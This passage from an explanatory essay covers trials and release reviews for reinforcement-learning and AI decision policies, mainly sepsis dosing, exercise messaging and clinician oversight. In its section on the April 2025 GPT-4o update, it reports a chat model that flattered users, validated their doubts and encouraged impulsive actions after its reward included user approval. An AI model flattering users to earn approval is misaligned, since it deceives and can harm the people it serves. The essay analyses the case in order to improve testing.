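REINFORCE also shows how confounding can return inside a randomised trial. Adherence was about 91% on days when patients received a text saying how many days they had recently taken their medicine, and 76% to 81% with other kinds of text. But the algorithm chose texts partly based on past adherence, so patients who were already doing well may have received more of that kind. Lauffenburger and colleagues also report that the algorithm's predictions explained more of the variation in adherence over time, but better prediction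 alone doesn't establish their inference that the algorithm learned to send more effective messages.

*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a less favourable result from a comparison with random messages. One group received tips whose type and timing an algorithm had personalised, another received tips without the algorithm, and a control group received only a message asking about their mood. Depression scores fell by 25% on average and anxiety scores by 24%, but the algorithm's group did no better overall than the others. Without those other groups, the falls would have looked like a success for the algorithm. It did appear to help people with mild depression, although the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data. The control group replied to more of the mood messages than either of the other groups.

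PEARL, the largest of these trials, tested daily exercise messages in the Fitbit app. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) randomised 13,463 users to no messages, random messages, messages based on an initial survey, or messages chosen by reinforcement learning. The reward was the change in steps over the 24 hours after a message, relative to the user's earlier average. The main outcome was the change in daily steps by the second month.

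| Extra daily steps with reinforcement learning | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no messages | +296 (p < 0.001) | +210 (p = 0.01) |
| Compared with random messages | +218 (p = 0.005) | Not significant |
| Compared with survey-based messages | +238 (p = 0.002) | Not significant |

According to the abstract, the adaptive approach outperformed fixed rules, but the main analysis at two months doesn't support that. Sending messages helped more than sending none, but the added benefit of learning was clear only in the first month, so a 30-day trial would have produced a more favorable result.

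It is unclear how much the algorithm could have added, because Lee and colleagues describe its exploration rate inconsistently. They write that it chose at random with probability ε, set at 0.7 or 0.8, which would make most of its messages random. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which implies that most were not random. If most were random, the algorithm's group had little room to outperform the random group.

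The main analysis also covered only 7,711 of the 13,463 people enrolled. Excluding people for their age or earlier step counts doesn't bias the result, because messages can't change either, but excluding them for missing step data could if the messages affected who kept wearing the device. Recorded steps are themselves a proxy for health, and a message could raise them by persuading someone to wear the tracker for longer.

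### Better care on paper

In two 2026 trials, AI tools that don't use reinforcement learning improved how staff worked but did not significantly change patient outcomes.

In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) randomised 66 emergency physicians in San Diego. A language model read patients' records, and physicians in the intervention group received quick feedback on whether they had followed the required set of sepsis treatments.

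Compliance was 82.9% in that group and 70.1% in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in intensive care admissions or in deaths within 30 days.

The largest improvement was in giving a required dose of fluid, which was not completed for 13.2% of control patients and 1.7% of the others. Boussina and colleagues describe this item as sensitive to documentation, so part of the gain may reflect better notes. The link between compliance and survival is also uncertain. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points to limited evidence for some of the required treatments.

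With only 301 patients, the trial had little power to detect a change in deaths. If 20% of control patients died, mortality in the intervention group would have had to fall to about 8% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If full compliance lowers a patient's risk of death by five percentage points, raising compliance by 13 points would lower mortality by 0.65 points, and detecting that would take about 59,000 patients per arm. A physician who rated the trial for a McMaster University service also doubted its power. Another rater noted that the intervention group had 180 patients and the control group 121, and that physicians who knew which group they were in might have selected patients differently.

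The other trial took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya and involved more than 9,600 patients. The tool suggested diagnoses and treatments while clinicians worked. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, experienced clinicians who didn't know which patients had AI-supported care rated that group's notes and treatment plans more highly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI-supported care and 2.0% of those without it.

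Assuming equal-sized groups and ignoring similarities between patients of the same clinician, that trial could reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to about 1.3%, but nothing much smaller. Detecting a fall to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients per arm, which fits the University of Birmingham's estimate that modest effects might need more than 100,000 patients. The result is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 0.4 percentage points to a harm of about 0.8. Neither trial shows that better process leaves patients no better off. Both show how easily a team can prove that it improved a process while learning almost nothing about whether patients benefited.

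### Releasing in stages

If a policy does well in a trial, the team can apply it to a small share of cases, then to larger shares. At each stage, the team should keep a randomly chosen comparison group under the old practice. In CAST, 8.3% of the treated patients died, and researchers could tell that this was too many only by comparing them with the placebo group.

The team should write its stopping rules before the first stage, and they should cover the proxy and the outcome together:

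1. Stop if the outcome is worse than in the comparison group by more than a limit fixed in advance.
2. Pause if the proxy has improved but the results rule out the gain in the outcome that it was supposed to bring.
3. Expand only when the results rule out any harm larger than the team has agreed to risk. An improved proxy is never enough.

Suppose the improvement in blood pressure is expected to reduce mortality from 20% to 18%, but the two groups have the same death rate. With 2,000 patients per arm, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the predicted gain is still possible. With 6,000 per arm, the margin is about 1.4 points, so the predicted gain falls outside it and the second rule applies.

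Small stages are likely to detect only large harms. With 500 patients per arm and a one-sided 5% test, a team would detect a rise in mortality from 20% to 25% about 60% of the time, and a rise to 22% about 19% of the time. Under the third rule, the team would need about 1,000 patients per arm to rule out a five-point rise and about 6,300 to rule out a two-point rise, assuming the policy is in fact harmless.

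Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. Testing the accumulating data five times, each at the 5% level, gives about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference when none exists. Trial statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test. A team may reasonably accept more false alarms for harm than for benefit, because a needless pause usually does less harm than failing to detect a death.

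Each stage has to last as long as the outcome takes to appear. If a lender doubles its new policy's share of customers every month but defaults take two years to appear, the policy will cover every customer before the first stage produces a result. A lender that expands faster has to rely on missed payments as an early signal, which the policy can change by granting payment holidays.

### When randomising seems wrong or too slow

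When good evidence already shows which treatment is better, assigning treatment by coin flip deprives half the participants of it. Without that evidence, people can be wrong about which group is being deprived. In CAST, the patients who received a placebo were less than half as likely to die as those who received the drugs. When nobody knows whether a policy helps, giving it to everyone is also an experiment, but one without a comparison group. If a hospital network can introduce a system at only a few sites at a time, drawing lots for the order deprives nobody of anything they would otherwise have had.

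Consent and harm to bystanders are harder problems. A patient in septic shock often can't agree to take part, and other road users never agreed to share a street with an experimental driving policy. Researchers can limit a trial to choices already within normal practice, such as two vasopressor thresholds that different hospitals use. That makes the trial easier to justify but leaves the policy's more unusual recommendations untested.

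The complaint about speed is partly justified. PEARL enrolled people between February and June 2024, and its results appeared in November 2026, by which time a company might have replaced the algorithm several times. But most of that delay came after the 60-day experiment had ended. Lee and colleagues also retrained the algorithm every week during the trial, so they were testing a fixed procedure for learning and updating. Such a result can remain useful after a particular policy has been replaced. A team that changes the reward, the available actions or the training method needs new evidence.

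When an experiment is impossible, routine practice sometimes happens to create similar conditions. If a hospital gives a drug whenever lactate reaches 4, patients at 3.9 and 4.1 should be nearly alike except for the treatment, so a jump in survival at the threshold would suggest that the drug works. The comparison doesn't show whether the drug works for patients far from the threshold, and it fails if doctors repeat a test until the result qualifies. A rule introduced in different regions in different months can allow a similar comparison, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

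Past trials may have tested individual actions even if none has tested the policy. A team can keep the policy's choices within the range those trials covered, and limit it to giving advice or taking actions that staff can quickly reverse. Any arrow in the causal model that none of this evidence tests stays marked "assumed", and a policy whose benefit depends on that arrow shouldn't act on its own where a mistake could kill someone.

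## Human review and the decision to release

After testing, some arrows in the causal graph will still be marked "assumed", and people have to decide whether to release the policy anyway. Reviewers who know the process can improve that decision because they have knowledge that is missing from both the records and the simulator.

Reviewers can name a missing cause. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues watched physicians work through sepsis cases with AI information on the screen. The AI indicated that one patient would do best without fluids or vasopressors. A physician disagreed because the patient's kidney results suggested hepatorenal syndrome, a kidney failure that accompanies liver disease and can call for a higher blood pressure. Reviewers can also spot an action with no plausible mechanism. Anyone who saw the graph of Ashton's house would ask how a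 button on a barometer could bring sunshine. Reviewers may also recognise records shaped by unrecorded decisions. When a sepsis policy gives less treatment as lactate rises, an intensive-care doctor may suspect that the records include patients whose families chose comfort care.

But people target proxies too. A panel of heart doctors in the 1980s would probably have approved a policy that had learned to suppress extra heartbeats. An assumed arrow in the causal model therefore remains untested even when a reviewer agrees with it.

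### How far doctors follow dosing advice

Reviewers may also defer to the system. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 sepsis cases described on a computer. In some cases, they had only the patient's details. In others, they also saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation of which measurements had influenced them most.

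| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendations changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. The study doesn't establish that doctors trust an AI more than their colleagues, because the AI and the colleagues recommended different doses and the reported tests compare each only with the baseline. It also can't show whether the doctors' decisions improved, because nobody knows the right dose.

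Doctors who rated the explanations as useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely than doctors who didn't. To find out whether an explanation helps reviewers, a team should therefore measure what the reviewers do with it. Several doctors said after the experiment that the measurements in the explanations made no physiological sense. A release review should collect doubts like these before the decision to release.

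### When the advice is dangerous

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses and then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written and presented as an AI's. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

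The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation themselves. In one of the two dangerous cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it.

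The false alarms matter more in practice than they did in the experiment, where a third of the recommendations were dangerous. If only 10 in 1,000 recommendations were dangerous and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 8 of those 10 and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be dangerous, and colleagues might learn to ignore the objections.

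The dangerous recommendations were also extreme overdoses or underdoses, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. A policy that targets blood pressure might instead recommend a slightly higher vasopressor dose, within the range that doctors use, and the monitor would then show the improvement they had hoped for. The experiment doesn't show whether doctors would stop such a recommendation.

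*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. The AI screen drew an average of 962 gaze fixations when the advice was dangerous and 704 when it was safe, and nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was dangerous and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a real difference.

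Festor and colleagues found no sign that doctors went back to the chart or the monitor to investigate dangerous advice. The doctors had already chosen their own doses, so they may have recognised dangerous advice by how far it was from their own choice. A reviewer who sees the policy's answer first would have no independent choice to compare it with.

### Explanations that reveal the fault

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment on diagnosis in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician viewed nine written cases. The researchers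 randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

Without help, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The researchers also deliberately built biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not restore it.

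Some heat maps showed the fault directly by highlighting areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age, not pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the map could have discarded the prediction. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

Other results vary with the task. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase wasn't statistically significant.

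None of these experiments gave clinicians a whole policy and several weeks to study it, so none measured how often a release review would catch a fault. They are still a good reason not to count an explanation as a safeguard until someone has measured which faults it helps people catch.

### Reasons that come after the answer

Sivaraman and colleagues studied how physicians use AI information in their reasoning. They observed six critical care teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud through four complex sepsis cases each, three of them with an AI display. The displays showed up to eight kinds of information, which the researchers call reasoning cues. These included unusual features of the case, risk scores, treatments that other clinicians had chosen and a recommended plan.

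Mentioning a treatment could lead physicians to consider it. In one case, 19 physicians saw a display that mentioned diuretics, which are drugs that remove fluid from the body. Twelve of them considered giving diuretics, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six physicians without a display considered them. With groups this small, a difference at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

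The physicians often rejected the AI's plans, especially when these contradicted their own assessment. But some surprising recommendations led them to find new reasons to follow the advice. They may have noticed something real or rationalised, and the study had no correct answers that would show which. In four cases, physicians dropped a plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it. Reviewers who rely on such comparisons could reject a good new treatment and approve a mistake that most doctors share.

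The physicians particularly valued statistics about similar patients, which one of them called "true data". One display showed whether patients who had received a given treatment did better than similar patients who hadn't. A physician who saw better survival with diuretics took this as a reason to give them. But the same kind of comparison made the useless sepsis drug look deadly, and diuretics will appear to save lives if doctors tend to give them to patients who are already recovering.

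### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A team can also release a model despite reviewers' doubts because its metrics are good. OpenAI described such a case in two posts about an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the fuller account.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines signals such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update brought together several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory of past conversations and fresher data.

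OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In a live comparison, or A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. OpenAI had discussed that risk internally, but none of its release tests measured it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because users had responded favourably.

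The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Approval is a proxy for being helped, so when it is part of the reward, a model can earn reward by flattering users without helping them. The fault was therefore in the reward and could have arisen without a false causal belief.

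The live comparison was a weak check on this fault because it also counted thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. If three independent checks each miss a fault one time in five, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But if all three count approval, a fault that raises approval can pass them all. The testers had only vague impressions, but they were judging the behaviour itself rather than how many users liked it. Because their judgement was independent of approval, there was reason to take their doubts seriously even though the numbers were good.

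A specific test could have replaced the vague doubt with evidence. For example, testers could give the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. If the model praises the plan only when it belongs to the user, testers have evidence of sycophancy that doesn't depend on asking anyone whether they liked the answer.

OpenAI announced that behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, could block a release even when live comparisons look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and live tests, and explain even small updates to users. It also planned to let some users opt in to early testing. In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help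 with flattery that users tire of, but people can also stay satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them.

One case can't show how often testers' doubts are right. The posts don't include the number of harmless updates that also felt slightly off to someone, and a company that stopped for every such remark might release very little. They also don't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake.

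### A published safety case for the AI Clinician

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert advice and published research to define four hazardous kinds of decision, and counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 recorded decision points.

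| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it could occur | Doctors' decisions that met the definition |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid when blood pressure is normal, central venous pressure is high and the patient has already retained much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

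(Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.)

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions. The original system would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made. For each hazard, the paper gives the medical reason for concern, its frequency, the change to the system, the new evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Other teams should copy that format because it lets readers see which claim each piece of evidence supports.

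The hazards are less convincing as a test of causal assumptions. All four depend on blood pressure, and none tests whether changing it helps the patient. The original reward counted only survival, but the new penalty also reduced the reward for leaving blood pressure low, which may be why the retrained system recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. A policy that raised blood pressure would do well on the first hazard whether or not this helped the patient. Treating very low pressure is sensible, so the penalty may still be right, but the safety case can't show whether the policy helps patients or only corrects their readings.

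Some of the decisions may not have been mistakes. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases that met the definition of the first hazard, and they tended to do so when patients were otherwise less ill. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated the low reading on purpose. They also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. In the second hazard, the drug may have caused the high pressure if the records average readings from before and after the dose.

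The count of 18,929 also comes from the training data, so it doesn't show how the retrained system would behave with new patients. It is still high for decisions that the paper calls obviously dangerous. A hard limit outside the learned policy could block all of these decisions, but doctors would need a way to override it for patients with unusual needs, such as some with bleeding around the brain.

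Festor and colleagues didn't estimate whether the hazardous decisions harmed patients, because off-policy evaluation is unreliable. Yet they used it to argue that the safer, retrained policy had lost little performance, estimating a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the reward kept the 2018 study's scale of 100 for survival and −100 for death, and if we ignore the discount, these values would mean that 99.75% of patients survive under the original policy and that half of the doctors' patients died. Such extreme estimates are a reason to distrust the evaluation.

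The paper describes its approach as necessary but not sufficient, and leaves field testing for later. The most useful addition would be a row for each causal assumption, in the same format as the rows for hazards.

### A procedure for the review

1. **Choose reviewers who didn't build the policy.** Include people who do the work that the records describe, such as bedside nurses, and someone who knows how staff entered the data. At least one reviewer should understand confounding well enough to question a comparison between treated and untreated patients.
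2. **Show them the causal graph and a selection of cases.** Start with the cases where policy and practice disagree most, because an unfamiliar action is more likely to expose a missing cause. Add a random sample of disagreements. Sixty such cases give about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of them, though the reviewers still have to recognise it. Add some cases of agreement too, since the policy may have copied a common mistake.
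3. **Ask for written answers before showing any results.** Each reviewer first writes what they would do, then sees the policy's action and writes how it could improve the outcome. A useful answer names every step and something else that should change if the explanation is right. For a vasopressor, it might say that higher pressure should restore blood flow to the kidneys, so urine output should rise within hours. A reviewer who can write only "lactate will fall" may have found a proxy. The policy's scores and the other reviewers' answers come afterwards.
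4. **Plant some known faults.** Include recommendations from a policy that the team has deliberately trained to chase a proxy, with doses in the normal range, and some from a policy known to work in the same simulator. This measures both missed faults and false alarms. If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted faults, the team shouldn't assume that they find more than 60% of real ones.
5. **Turn each doubt into a test that doesn't depend on the suspected proxy.** If the worry is that users reward flattery, more user ratings won't settle it.
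6. **Name the people who can block the release.** They should not depend on the launch for a bonus or promotion. They record each objection, the test that answered it and the reason for the final decision.

A reviewer's objection should delay the release until someone has tested it, but it should not be an automatic veto, because vetoes would often block sound policies. If five reviewers each independently objected to a sound policy 29% of the time, as the doctors did with safe advice, at least one would object 82% of the time. If an objection can't be tested, the people with authority to block the release have to weigh the possible harm from releasing the policy against the drawbacks of waiting.

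The review should produce a list of assumptions that anyone can check. For a sepsis dosing policy, part of it might look like this:

| Assumption | Supporting test | What would count against it | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressors raise blood pressure | Experiments in similar patients | No rise after a dose | The policy may rely on it within the tested doses |
| Raising moderately low pressure prevents deaths | None yet | A trial in which pressure rises but deaths don't fall | A doctor approves each dose, and a trial comes first |
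| Lowering lactate prevents deaths | None | Lower lactate without better survival | Remove lactate from the reward |
| The records include every important reason for a dose | Negative controls, which cover only some causes | A difference that existed before treatment | Don't claim a benefit from past records alone |

An empty entry in the second column, which is for tests, is useful information. Reviewers can explain why an assumption seems reasonable, but that explanation belongs in a separate note.

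### What the law asks for

The main rules in Europe and the United States don't explicitly require developers to test causal assumptions, but several give reviewers grounds to ask for such a test.

Article 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to manage foreseeable risks throughout a system's life and to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. A reviewer could argue that a proxy-targeting error is a foreseeable risk. But a provider could choose time in the target blood-pressure range as its metric, and would then be testing the proxy.

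Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to enable human overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't specify what share of faults overseers must catch. That omission matters because having the evidence on the screen didn't protect the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

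The most relevant duty is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs, which the EU AI Act calls feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for cases where a model's outputs change the distribution of its later data. A fixed dosing policy that raises blood pressure and then reads the new value has a loop in this broader sense. The Act's sentence on feedback loops doesn't cover it because the policy has stopped learning, but the same article's general requirement for resilience to errors still applies.

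These duties don't yet bind most providers. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices agree on changes in advance through "predetermined change control plans". In its non-binding guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The FDA doesn't ask for a causal graph, but a manufacturer could write into the protocol that any change to the reward or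 the available actions requires a new test by intervention. According to Malcom and Smith, the FDA has also called for AI models whose reasoning clinicians can review, but the experiment they describe shows that such a review can fail.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the long-standing guidance on bank models in 2011. They called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people independent enough to get a model changed. They also asked banks to examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor the model and compare its predictions with actual results. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a lender has to check the version in force. The 2011 text doesn't explicitly require a causal test, but a reviewer examining a lending policy's design could ask for evidence that payment holidays lead to more repaid loans. Comparing predicted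 with actual missed payments wouldn't provide that evidence.
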